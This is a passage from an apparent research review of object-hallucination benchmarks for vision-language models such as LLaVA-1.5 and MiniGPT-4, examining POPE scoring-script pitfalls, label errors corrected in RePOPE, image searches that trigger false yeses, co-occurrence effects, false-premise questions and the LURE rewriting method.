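The two sets of scores for the original LLaVA differ by three to eight points. The two tests used different model sizes and different prompts. Liu and colleagues added "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" to each question, while Li and colleagues used the question alone. Neither paper separates the effect of model size from the effect of the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested both the original LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5, so their figures are better for comparing the two models.

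Jayakumar and Thilak's counts also show that LLaVA-1.5-7B missed objects more often than it hallucinated them. On the adversarial version, it confirmed 182 absent objects, or 12 per cent of them, while MiniGPT-4 confirmed 50 per cent. It also denied 326 objects that COCO lists as present, so nearly two thirds of its 508 wrong answers were not hallucinations. On the random version, it gave 43 false yeses and 309 false noes. A higher F1 for this model may therefore mostly reflect fewer missed objects, and the number of false yeses is a more direct measure of hallucination.

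### How the scoring script can change the result

Everyone who runs POPE on COCO uses the same published questions, so the choice of images cannot explain differences between papers, as it can with CHAIR. Jayakumar and Thilak still found that adversarial F1 scores for unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B ranged from 73.5 to 82.1 across six papers.

The way a script reads the answer can change a model's score by several points. Some scripts ignore the generated text and take as the answer whichever of "yes" and "no" the model rates more likely as the next token. But the vocabulary contains several tokens for each word, with or without a capital letter and with or without a space in front. LLaVA-1.5-7B produced the capitalised form with a space in all 9,000 questions, so a script that compares only the lower-case forms without a space is comparing tokens that the model never output.

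On the adversarial version, this error caused 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers to be counted as "yes". The yes-rate rose from 45 to 76 per cent and F1 fell from 82.2 to 76.1, although the model's answers had not changed. Five of the six papers report an adversarial gain from their own method smaller than this 6.1-point shift. None of the six states how the answers were read, so Jayakumar and Thilak could not tell whether any of them made the error. The compressed weights may also have affected their own baseline.

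Errors in extracting a model's answers can also distort its score. Jayakumar and Thilak searched InstructBLIP's decoded output for the first "yes" or "no", but the search picked up the wrong words and gave an F1 of 66.7 on every version. Reading the answer tokens correctly gave scores between 82 and 88. An F1 of exactly 66.7 can therefore result from a faulty script as well as from a model that always answers "yes".

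Li and colleagues argued that POPE is stable because its scores barely change with the wording of the question. They asked the original LLaVA about objects in four ways, such as "Can you see a chair in the image?", and F1 ranged only from 66.7 to 68.7. The same model's CHAIR<sub>I</sub> scores ranged from 10.5 to 18.8 per cent across four description prompts. The narrow F1 range is weak evidence for POPE, because a model that says "yes" to nearly everything will score about 66.7 under any wording.

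Other models' answers depend more on how the question is worded. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) tried 11 wordings on images that had already triggered false yeses. PaliGemma, a small open model from Google, answered yes 72 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 19 points, but only 31 per cent of the time when the wording resembled its training questions. The yes-rate of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, varied by only about 7 points.

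### Whether the answers match the model's descriptions

Li and colleagues compared POPE answers with captions from the same models, because a model might answer "yes" when asked about an absent refrigerator but never mention one in a description. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects, and only 5 of them appeared in its captions. Its captions mentioned 1,034 objects, and it had answered "yes" for 961 (93 per cent) of them. InstructBLIP's answers and captions agreed completely.

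The check is less convincing than it looks because most objects in a caption really are in the image, and a model should confirm those anyway. Li and colleagues do not separately report how often the models confirm objects they hallucinated in their captions, which would be more useful. MiniGPT-4 also did not answer "yes" for 73 of the objects mentioned in its captions, but it answered "no" for only 5 of them. Its answers for the other 68 may have contained neither word, a problem that Li and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

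*THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes a more direct comparison. Kaul and colleagues had 11 models of about 7 billion parameters describe 5,000 COCO images in detail. For each of the 80 COCO categories, three small language models then each answered three versions of a question about whether the description said the object was in the image. A judgement counted only if all nine answers agreed. This method can recognise that a description of a fruit display as "inviting for shoppers" does not mean there are people in the image, whereas CHAIR would count a person. From a human check of 165 descriptions, Kaul and colleagues estimate that 4.3 per cent of their method's judgements are wrong, compared with 8.8 per cent of CHAIR's.

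The 11 models ranked very differently by POPE than by the accuracy of their descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.2 (1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation). With so few models, this estimate is rough, and the true correlation could be as high as about 0.7. Even so, readers clearly cannot use POPE alone to determine which model writes more accurate descriptions.

LLaVA-1.5 is one of the models whose rank changes. Kaul and colleagues compared it with a version of the older LLaVA that they built from the official code. In the table, precision is the share of described objects that are present in the image, averaged over categories. The F0.5 score combines precision and recall, giving more weight to precision. Objects365 is a photograph dataset with a larger set of categories, and neither model trained on it.

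| Model | POPE F1 | Precision of descriptions, COCO (%) | F0.5, COCO | F0.5, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older LLaVA | 73.0 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 45.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.1 | 69.9 | 66.8 | 48.4 |

LLaVA-1.5 scores 13 points higher than the original LLaVA on POPE, but its descriptions of COCO images contain a larger share of false objects. MiniGPT-4's descriptions, with a precision of 79.9 per cent, are also more precise than LLaVA-1.5's. On Objects365, however, LLaVA-1.5 does slightly better than both models. CHAIR results from separate papers also favour LLaVA-1.5 over the original LLaVA, although the papers used different prompts and model sizes. The evidence that LLaVA-1.5's descriptions got worse is therefore mixed, but none of these results shows an improvement in descriptions as large as the one on POPE.

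A model's description of an image can differ from its answer to a yes-or-no question about the same image. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 was asked what was happening in a photograph and described a man hanging clothes on a line attached to a moving car. It mentioned a traffic light only when asked whether there was one, answering that there was and that the man was standing near it.

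Kaul and colleagues also object that POPE asks too few questions. They asked each model about all 80 object categories for all 5,000 images, a total of 400,000 questions. LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 81.9 to 58.7 per cent and its F1 from 86.1 to 69.7. The older LLaVA's F1 fell from 73.0 to 14.3. Kaul and colleagues conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination.

Much of this drop comes from the mix of questions. If a typical image contains three or four of the 80 categories, there are about 20 absent objects for every present one, so even a low rate of false yeses produces many of them. On that assumption, LLaVA-1.5's figures imply that it said yes to only 2 or 3 per cent of absent objects, close to the 3 per cent in Jayakumar and Thilak's random version, but this is still about two false objects per image. POPE's adversarial questions are harder than average, so they overstate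 the chance of a false yes on any one question. POPE also asks about equal numbers of present and absent objects, so its results don't show how many false yeses a full list of questions would produce.

Estimates of how often LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" differ. Kaul and colleagues' POPE precision and recall imply a rate of about 55 per cent if half the questions asked about objects that were in the image, whereas Jayakumar and Thilak measured 41 to 45 per cent. LLaVA-1.5 is much closer than the original LLaVA to answering "yes" and "no" equally often, but these results do not show which answer it favours.

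### Errors in POPE's labels

Some of POPE's reference answers are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel all 500 images and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question.

| POPE's label | Wrong (%) | Ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| Absent, random version | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Absent, popular version | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Absent, adversarial version | 2.2 | 7.3 |

Most wrong "present" labels involve lookalikes. For example, COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley on a plate as broccoli. In the wrong "absent" labels, they had usually overlooked something small or partly hidden, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Some cases are ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Popular and adversarial questions have more wrong "absent" labels because they are about objects likely to be in the scene.

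Neuhaus and Hein created RePOPE by correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous questions, leaving between 2,684 and 2,774 questions in each version, according to *SpecLook* (2026). They then scored 17 open models on both the original and the corrected labels. The table shows five of these models, with F1 averaged over the three versions.

| Model | POPE F1 | POPE rank | RePOPE F1 | RePOPE rank | Yes-rate on POPE (%) |
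|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 | 1 | 91.3 | 10 | 54.0 |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 | 3 | 94.2 | 1 | 46.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7 | 4 | 91.1 | 12 | 52.8 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 | 12 | 94.1 | 2 | 43.7 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4 | 14 | 92.9 | 4 | 41.2 |

The models that fell after the correction had answered yes more often than the models that rose. Under the old labels, a model was marked correct if it mistook the parsley for broccoli and wrong if it answered no. On the random version, false yeses almost doubled for most models with the corrected labels, so the old labels had counted about half of them as correct.

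Wrong labels can also make a model look worse than it is. Augustin and colleagues examined 137 apparent false yeses from PaliGemma on POPE and found that the object was in the image in 25.5 per cent of cases, while another 22.6 per cent were ambiguous. In *SpecLook*, a paper on faster image-reading agents, 234 of the answers the system gave after a single look at the image were wrong by POPE's labels. Under RePOPE's labels, 137 of those answers were correct, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were clear mistakes.

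Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 models, but not LLaVA-1.5 or MiniGPT-4. Correcting the labels would probably raise LLaVA-1.5-7B's recall. About 140 of the 1,500 objects labeled "present" are not in the images, and some of these are likely to be among the 326 for which the model answered "no" in Jayakumar and Thilak's test.

### Whether POPE still separates models

A benchmark is saturated when most models score so close to the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. On POPE, the 17 models' average F1 scores all fall between 85.7 and 90.1. LLaVA-1.5-7B, released in 2023, averages 85.9 based on Liu and colleagues' figures. It is therefore within about four points of the best of these newer models, and labelling errors can account for differences of that size. Neuhaus and Hein note that correcting the labels does little to reduce the saturation, since many models still answer correctly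 for more than 90 per cent of both present and absent objects.

Results for individual newer models are hard to interpret. *See Different, Think Better* (2025) reports that Qwen2-VL has an accuracy of 90.7, 89.3 and 87.3 per cent on the random, popular and adversarial versions. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) reports 81.4, 82.5 and 82.3 per cent for its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, under greedy decoding, with F1 scores between 80.6 and 81.8. Those F1 scores are lower than LLaVA-1.5's, but they do not show that Qwen2.5-VL hallucinates frequently, because its accuracy and F1 together imply that it wrongly answered "no" about present objects more often than it wrongly answered "yes" about absent ones.

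POPE can still identify a model with a serious fault, as it did with MiniGPT-4 and the original LLaVA, but it is much less useful for ranking models that score above 85. Researchers continue to report it. *InternVL3.5* (2025) uses it as one of three hallucination benchmarks for a new family of models, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a hallucination detector. The 84.9 per cent accuracy that the second paper lists for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE is how often the detector correctly judged the model's answers, so it is not comparable with the scores above.

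Models still differ widely on harder questions about objects. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tests models on several images at once. Two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, scored 64.4 and 63.1 per cent, while the average for 29 models was 36.1 per cent. The task also requires keeping track of which image contains what, so the scores do not measure hallucination alone.

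### Searching for images that trigger false yeses

Augustin and colleagues made the test harder in a different way, by searching ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for pictures that lead a model to say an absent object is present. Their method, DASH, needs no human labels during the search. They ran it for 380 kinds of object on PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT.

The search begins with 50 queries for each object. In the simpler variant, a language model writes descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. In the other variant, an image generator produces pictures designed to fool the model under test. Augustin and colleagues adjust the generator's input C to make the following sum as small as possible, where q(C) is the generated picture:

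$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{"Yes"} \mid q(C)) \;-\; \log\bigl(1 - p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object} \mid q(C))\bigr)$$

The first term is small when the model is confident that the object is there, and the second is small when a separate object detector is confident that it is not. Without the second term, the generator could succeed by drawing the object.

The generated pictures serve only as search queries. For each query, DASH retrieves 20 similar real images and keeps those where the model's answer is "yes" but the detector does not find the object. It then retrieves 50 neighbours of each remaining image to see whether the mistake recurs, and groups similar images into clusters. The search found more than 950,000 images in over 19,000 clusters. People checked 3,800 of PaliGemma's images, found the object in 5.2 per cent of them and judged 7.8 per cent ambiguous. This error rate is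 much lower than the one among PaliGemma's false "yes" answers on POPE.

Some clusters have an obvious explanation. For example, PaliGemma reported a ptarmigan, a bird that lives on mountainsides, in pictures of mountainsides without one. Other clusters have no obvious explanation. PaliGemma also reported a leopard in pictures of beads, and LLaVA-NeXT reported a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs. POPE's adversarial questions would miss these cases because they are based on which objects often appear together in COCO.

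Many of the images also led to false "yes" answers from models not used in the search. Three versions of LLaVA-NeXT that differ only in their language model answered "yes" to 49, 31 and 26 per cent of the images that the simpler variant had found for PaliGemma. The version with Vicuna, which LLaVA-1.5 also uses, had the highest rate. It also answered "yes" most often when the object was present, so part of the difference may be a general tendency to answer "yes".

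Augustin and colleagues built a smaller benchmark, DASH-B, from images that fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. It has 1,341 human-checked images without the object being asked about and a matching set with it. The table shows how often each model correctly answered "no" when the object was absent.

| Model | Absent objects rejected, POPE (%) | Absent objects rejected, DASH-B (%) |
|---|---|---|
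| PaliGemma2-3B | 97.3 | 40.9 |
| Ovis2-8B | 94.9 | 44.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.8 | 60.1 |

GPT-4o-mini did best on DASH-B, rejecting 76.7 per cent of the absent objects. These figures show that a model can reject nearly all of POPE's absent objects and still have systematic weaknesses. They are not hallucination rates for ordinary photographs, because Augustin and colleagues selected images that had fooled other models. When they trained PaliGemma on images from the search, its accuracy rose from 56.4 to 68.0 per cent on DASH-B and fell from 87.2 to 86.4 per cent on POPE.

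## Which absent objects get described, and when

LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 tend to describe ordinary objects that are absent but would fit the scene, like the knife and cup that LLaVA-1.5 added to its description of a pizza on a table. Both make more of these mistakes late in a long description than at the start. LLaVA-1.5 also does worse when a question covers several objects at once, and much worse when the question is worded as if an absent object were present.

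Most of the work on common objects, co-occurrence and position used MiniGPT-4 and the original LLaVA rather than LLaVA-1.5. The studies of multi-object questions and false premises tested LLaVA-1.5 but not MiniGPT-4.

### Common objects and their usual companions

In 2023, Li and colleagues proposed that vision-language models tend to invent objects that are common in their training images. They also proposed that an object in the picture can lead a model to invent others that often appear with it. For example, a model shown a laptop might add a keyboard and a mouse. They checked both ideas on descriptions of COCO images written by MiniGPT-4 and the original LLaVA, each with 13 billion parameters, and two other models.

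Their measure is the hit ratio. For each description, it is the share of hallucinated objects that belong to the k most frequent COCO categories, and they average this over descriptions:

$$\mathrm{HR}_A@k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathrm{Hit}@k(i)}{\mathrm{Hallucinated}(i)}$$

Hallucinated(i) is the number of hallucinated objects in description i, and Hit@k(i) is how many of them are in the top k categories. If the hallucinated objects in a description are a chair, a cup and a toaster, and only the chair and the cup are in the top ten, Hit@10(i)/Hallucinated(i) is 2/3. Li and colleagues define n as the total number of images, but the average can only include descriptions with at least one hallucinated object, because the others would require dividing by zero.

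A second version, HR<sub>C</sub>, covers only images that contain a particular object, such as a dining table. It uses the k categories that most often appear with that object.

| Measure | Model | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent categories | MiniGPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| | Original LLaVA | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Companions of a dining table | MiniGPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
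| | Original LLaVA | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Companions of a chair | MiniGPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| | Original LLaVA | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Companions of a car | MiniGPT-4 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| | Original LLaVA | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

An even spread over COCO's 80 categories would give the top ten a ratio of only 0.125, so the models clearly do not invent objects at random. The higher ratio does not show that common objects are especially prone to hallucination, because the models also mention common objects more often when they are present. If the top ten categories also made up 46 per cent of the correct mentions, a mention of a common object would be as reliable as a mention of a rare one. Li and colleagues do not report that share, so the ratio has no baseline. A fair baseline would also account for how many images lack each object, since a model can hallucinate a person only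 in an image without people, and COCO has fewer images without people than without toasters.

The link between how common an object is and how often it is hallucinated depends heavily on the ten most frequent categories. When Li and colleagues pooled all the hallucinated objects, these ten accounted for 45 per cent of MiniGPT-4's and 48 per cent of LLaVA's. Among less common categories, frequency was a poor predictor. Those ranked 51st to 60th made up 8.8 per cent of LLaVA's hallucinated objects, almost three times the share of those ranked 31st to 40th. Datta and Sundararaman likewise found that the three most frequent COCO categories were overrepresented among the objects that both models hallucinated.

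The objects that usually appear with dining tables probably include several of COCO's most common categories, such as people and chairs, so a model that simply favoured common objects would also score well on the dining-table images. The MiniGPT-4 sample is also small. Every pooled percentage that Li and colleagues report for its dining-table images is an even whole number, which suggests only about 50 hallucinated objects and a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

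POPE provides better evidence because it gives a separate error rate for each kind of absent object. MiniGPT-4 wrongly answered "yes" at a rate of 27 per cent for random objects, 46 per cent for common ones and 50 per cent for co-occurring ones. POPE's labelling errors are too few to explain the first increase. The second is small, so these results support an effect of frequency more clearly than one of co-occurrence.

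For LLaVA-1.5, there is clearer evidence on co-occurrence. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B about one absent object chosen at random and one that the rest of the scene made likely. To find the likely objects, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between pairs of objects:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

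Here p(a,b) is the share of images that contain both objects, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares that contain a and b respectively. A high PMI means that two objects appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, so an object cannot rank high just because it is common. Khayatan and colleagues added up each candidate's PMI with every object in the picture and chose the absent candidate with the highest total. For a picture of a baseball game, the likely object was a baseball cap and the random one was a statue.

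In a set of 3,000 images with objects drawn from COCO's labels, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered yes to 9 per cent of questions about random absent objects and 45 per cent of those about likely ones. In a second set of 3,000, whose wider range of objects came from an automatic detector, the figures were 13 and 38 per cent. Automatic tools also checked that the objects were absent, and they may mislabel likely objects more often than random ones. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, wrongly answered yes for about 20 per cent of the likely objects, so mislabelling probably explains a minority of LLaVA-1.5's errors.

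### Whether COCO training explains the pattern

Li and colleagues attribute the preference for common objects to instruction tuning, because developers built most of the instruction data from COCO images. This explanation fits the original LLaVA, whose instruction examples all concern COCO images, but it fits MiniGPT-4 poorly. Zhu and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4 on web images, using Conceptual Captions, SBU and LAION in the first stage and Conceptual Captions in the second. Even so, the two models have nearly the same hit ratio for the ten most frequent categories, 0.461 for MiniGPT-4 and 0.462 for LLaVA.

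MiniGPT-4 had some earlier exposure to COCO, which was among the 129 million images used to train its Q-Former. But COCO has just over 300,000 images, about a quarter of one per cent of that total. It would need an influence far out of proportion to its size to give MiniGPT-4 the same tendencies as a model trained for three full passes on COCO conversations.

A simpler explanation is that the objects most common in COCO are also common in other photographs and in writing. MiniGPT-4's frozen Vicuna could have learned from text alone that tables go with chairs. The test images also come from COCO, so they show scenes where these objects are plausible. The hit ratios cannot separate these causes. To isolate the effect of the instruction data, researchers would have to change how often objects appear in it, retrain the same model and see whether its hallucinations change.

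Some evidence suggests that COCO training adds to a more general tendency. Datta and Sundararaman measured how close in meaning each hallucinated object was to other objects by representing their names as vectors and calculating cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The table gives each hallucinated object's highest similarity to any object in each group, averaged across hallucinated objects, for two ways of making the vectors.

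| Compared with | LLaVA, GloVe | MiniGPT-4, GloVe | LLaVA, MiniLM | MiniGPT-4, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in the image or already mentioned | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Three most frequent COCO categories | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

With both kinds of vector, LLaVA's hallucinated objects are closer to COCO's most common categories than MiniGPT-4's are. Which model's hallucinations are closer to the image and the earlier text depends on the kind of vector used. LLaVA's instruction data is based on COCO, which could explain the first result, but the two models also differ in their vision encoders and projectors.

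Datta and Sundararaman also looked at the influence of text the model had already written. Of the objects LLaVA hallucinated, 20 per cent were the most frequent companion in COCO of an object mentioned earlier in the description. This figure has no baseline either. "Person" is probably the most frequent companion of many categories, so a hallucinated person would often count towards the 20 per cent.

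### Uncertain words and late mentions

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, examined co-occurrence, uncertainty and position in MiniGPT-4's descriptions. They used 5,000 COCO images for co-occurrence and 200 for the other two, and marked hallucinations by hand for the position analysis.

Their co-occurrence score for a description s is

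$$\mathrm{CoScore}_s = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{hallucinated}}\ \sum_{j \neq i}\frac{|S(o_i)\cap S(o_j)|}{|S(o_i)|+|S(o_j)|}$$

where S(o) is the set of descriptions that mention object o, and j runs over all the other objects in the description. If 100 descriptions mention a fork, 300 mention a table and 80 mention both, the pair contributes 80/400, or 0.2.

The outer sum in Zhou and colleagues' published formula for the co-occurrence score includes only hallucinated objects, so a description without any must score zero. They found higher scores for descriptions with hallucinations than for those without, but the formula guarantees this difference, so it is not evidence about co-occurrence.

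They also offer a mathematical argument, using a simplified model in which evidence for one object adds to the score for a second. Let ρ be the share of training examples that contain both objects. After cancelling ρ from the top and bottom of the fraction, and leaving out a term that vanishes as the training set grows, their formula for the error on the second object is

$$\text{error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{A}{\sqrt{A+2\kappa/\rho}}\right)$$

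Here A is the strength of the evidence for the two objects, κ is the number of features divided by the number of training examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula implies that the error falls as ρ rises. With A and κ both equal to 1, it falls from 38 per cent at ρ = 0.2 to 30 per cent at ρ = 0.8. Zhou and colleagues conclude the opposite, and therefore that reducing co-occurrence in the training data would help. Support for the claim that co-occurrence contributes to hallucination has to come from experiments such as Khayatan and colleagues'.

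The other two measures are uncertainty and position. The uncertainty of an object is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the object's word just before writing it. In one example, MiniGPT-4 described people around a table and then mentioned a window that was not there. It had given "window" a probability of only 0.15 and "book" only 0.17. With natural logarithms, the uncertainty of "window" is 1.9, compared with 0.1 for a word with a probability of 0.9. The position of an object is its place in the text divided by the length of the text, so it runs from 0 to 1.

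Zhou and colleagues report what share of the objects in each risky group were hallucinations. The first row of the table gives the overall rate, which is only a rough comparison because they measured it on a different set of COCO images.

| Objects | MiniGPT-4 (% hallucinated) | Original LLaVA (% hallucinated) |
|---|---|---|
| All (CHAIR<sub>I</sub>) | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| With above-average co-occurrence | 10.6 | 24.3 |
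| With above-average uncertainty | 22.1 | 10.3 |
| Late in the description | 22.7 | 33.1 |

The co-occurrence row must have been calculated with something other than the published formula, because under that formula every description with an above-average score would contain a hallucination. Uncertain words were about three times as likely as average to be hallucinations in MiniGPT-4, but no more likely than average in LLaVA. A model can therefore hallucinate an object with low uncertainty, and a method that checks only uncertain words would miss it.

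In both models, objects mentioned late in a description were about three times as likely as the average mention to be hallucinated. Zhou and colleagues also found hallucinations concentrated towards the end in a larger set of 5,000 COCO images, in short captions from other models, and in hand-checked descriptions of images from ImageNet and Conceptual Captions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR scores at the 64- and 512-token limits suggest the same pattern.

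Zhou and colleagues suggest that early mistakes and uncertainties accumulate and make later errors more likely. Another possible explanation is that descriptions usually begin with the main subject and end with small or unclear background objects, which would be harder to identify wherever they were mentioned.

### Rewriting the suspect objects

Zhou and colleagues used the three features to build LURE, a model that rewrites finished descriptions. They took 5,000 images and descriptions from the original LLaVA's training data. They had GPT-3.5 add to the descriptions objects that would fit the scene and objects that MiniGPT-4 had been unsure about. They then replaced uncertain objects and objects mentioned late in the description with a placeholder, and trained a copy of MiniGPT-4 to recover the original description from the image and the altered text. Training took about ten minutes on one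 A100 GPU.

To correct a new description, LURE first substitutes the placeholder for uncertain objects and objects mentioned late in the description. The trained copy then uses the image to fill in or remove each placeholder. The table shows the results on 5,000 COCO images.

| Model | CHAIR<sub>S</sub> before and after (%) | CHAIR<sub>I</sub> before and after (%) | Average length before and after (words) |
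|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 26.8, 19.7 | 7.3, 4.9 | 67, 57 |
| Original LLaVA | 54.0, 27.1 | 11.3, 6.4 | 103, 96 |

LURE removed 41 per cent of MiniGPT-4's hallucinated objects and 57 per cent of LLaVA's, but only 0.7 and 2.2 per cent of the correct ones. Shorter text may still explain part of the fall in MiniGPT-4's CHAIR<sub>S</sub>. The LeHaCE study's fitted line for this model rises by 0.32 points per word, so cutting ten words would account for about three points of the seven-point fall. A similar estimate for LLaVA accounts for only about two points of the 27-point fall.

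The improvement also held outside COCO. Human annotators checked descriptions of 200 ImageNet pictures and found that rewriting reduced the share containing hallucinations from 31.5 to 22.5 per cent for MiniGPT-4 and from 58 to 24 per cent for LLaVA.

Zhou and colleagues then tested LURE on MiniGPT-4's descriptions, leaving out one feature at a time. CHAIR<sub>S</sub> rose from 19.7 per cent to 22.6 without co-occurrence, 21.2 without uncertainty and 22.3 without position. Leaving out co-occurrence did not change CHAIR<sub>I</sub>. LURE still worked without any one of the features. These results show that the features help locate mistakes, but a late position can be a useful warning sign even if it does not cause them.

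LURE's rewritten descriptions also helped the original LLaVA answer POPE questions, but LLaVA's own uncorrected descriptions produced most of the same gain. On the adversarial questions for A-OKVQA images, LLaVA's accuracy was 50.1 per cent with the image and question alone, 65.1 per cent with its uncorrected description added to the prompt, and 69.9 per cent with LURE's version added instead.

### Several objects in one question

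In *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) drew red boxes around five objects in an image and asked models to name all five from a list of 50 categories. They also asked about each box separately. Every box contains a real object, so a mistake means giving that object the wrong name, which is a narrower fault than describing an object that isn't in the image.

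The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy. Chen and colleagues took the images from the training and held-out parts of two labelled datasets, COCO and ADE20K.

| Images | Boxed objects | All five together (% correct) | One at a time (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Random mix | 21.3 | 30.6 |
| Training | All the same category | 52.4 | 60.9 |
| Training | All different | 7.7 | 12.7 |
| Held-out | Random mix | 14.0 | 27.0 |
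| Held-out | All the same category | 31.9 | 54.4 |
| Held-out | All different | 4.0 | 11.1 |

LLaVA-1.5 did worse in every row when it had to name all five objects together. But its accuracy was often low even for single objects, which suggests it had trouble with the task itself. Some errors may come from misreading the boxes or not answering in the required format, and the scores do not separate these from failures to recognise an object.

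Chen and colleagues showed LLaVA 1.6, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, images with four boxed objects of one category and a fifth of another, and supplied the correct names for the first four. The model almost always repeated the earlier name for the fifth object, so its accuracy on that object fell to nearly zero, compared with 23.4 per cent when it was asked about that object alone. Earlier text can therefore mislead a model even when the text is correct, so errors in a description do not always come from an accumulation of earlier mistakes.

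Position by itself made little difference in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.6. The researchers chose the order of the objects in this test, so the model could not leave the hard ones until last. The result gives limited support to the idea that late errors in ordinary descriptions partly reflect which objects come late. The support is limited because five short names are much shorter than a hundred-word description.

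In the same analysis, when LLaVA 1.6 gave a wrong name, the name tended to be a category that is common in COCO. The model was also less likely to misname an object from a common category. Familiarity therefore seems to make a real object easier for this model to recognise, but also to make its name a more likely wrong guess. Errors were more frequent when a category's objects together covered little of the image, and slightly more frequent away from the centre. The model also favoured names near the start of the list in the prompt.

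### Questions that assume an absent object

A question such as "What colour is the chair?" implies that there is a chair. In the paper that introduced LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues showed the model a picture of a beach and a city skyline and asked what was happening in the desert. LLaVA-1.5 replied that there were no deserts in the image. The original LLaVA described the skyline and the beach, but added that the scene was in a desert.

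However, the prompt also told both models to point out any factual errors in the question. A desert is also unlikely to appear on a beach, and this is only one example.

Khayatan and colleagues tested false premises on a much larger scale and without such a warning. They asked for a detail about each of the likely but absent objects from their yes-or-no questions. For the baseball picture, they asked what logo was on the batter's cap. A language model then judged whether each answer rejected the premise.

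| Model | Rejected the premise, COCO objects (%) | Rejected the premise, wider range of objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 29.1 | 23.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.8 | 64.3 |

LLaVA-1.5 accepted the false premise about 94 per cent of the time. Poor recognition cannot explain most of these errors. When Khayatan and colleagues asked directly whether the same COCO objects were present, the model correctly answered no in 54.6 per cent of cases. So in at least 48 per cent of the images, it answered no to the direct question but accepted the object when the question assumed it was there. On CP-Bench, a separate test of false premises, LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected only 0.5 per cent of them.

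Khayatan and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B further on 20,000 examples, each with a better and a worse answer to the same request, changing only the language model. In the more effective of two versions, the share of false premises that the model rejected rose from 6 to 85 per cent, averaged over the two sets of images. When asked directly about the likely absent objects, it answered no 81 per cent of the time, up from 58.5 per cent.

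Part of this improvement came from the model answering "no" more often in general. The share of present objects that it confirmed fell from 95 to 84 per cent, and its accuracy on CP-Bench questions with true premises fell from 100 to 72 per cent. But the model also became better at distinguishing present objects from likely absent ones. The gap between its yes-rates for the two groups grew from 53 to 66 points after the training. Since the vision encoder and projector stayed the same, the visual tokens must already have carried information that the original language model was not using.

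## Testing the vision encoder and the language model separately

When LLaVA-1.5 reports a chair that isn't in the image, the visual features may be too vague to rule one out, or they may be clear enough but the language model fails to use them. Khayatan and colleagues' retraining result suggests that the second explanation is true of at least some errors.

Other researchers have tested the components separately, and they disagree about which one causes object hallucination. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, blame the vision encoder and the projector. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, blame the language model. Both groups tested CLIP on its own and got an accuracy of about 83 per cent. They disagree mostly because they designed their tests differently, and neither result rules out the other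 explanation. There is much less evidence for MiniGPT-4, but it points to the language model.

### Replacing the image with a list of objects

Jing and colleagues tested the language model by replacing each image with COCO's list of the objects in it, as text, and asking the usual POPE questions. They tested both the Vicuna inside LLaVA-1.5 and the original Vicuna 1.5, which had not been trained on images.

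| Language model | Input | Random (% correct) | Popular (% correct) | Adversarial (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image | 87.4 | 86.6 | 85.1 |
| Original Vicuna-7B | Object list | 92.7 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Vicuna-7B from LLaVA-1.5 | Object list | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Image | 91.3 | 88.3 | 84.3 |
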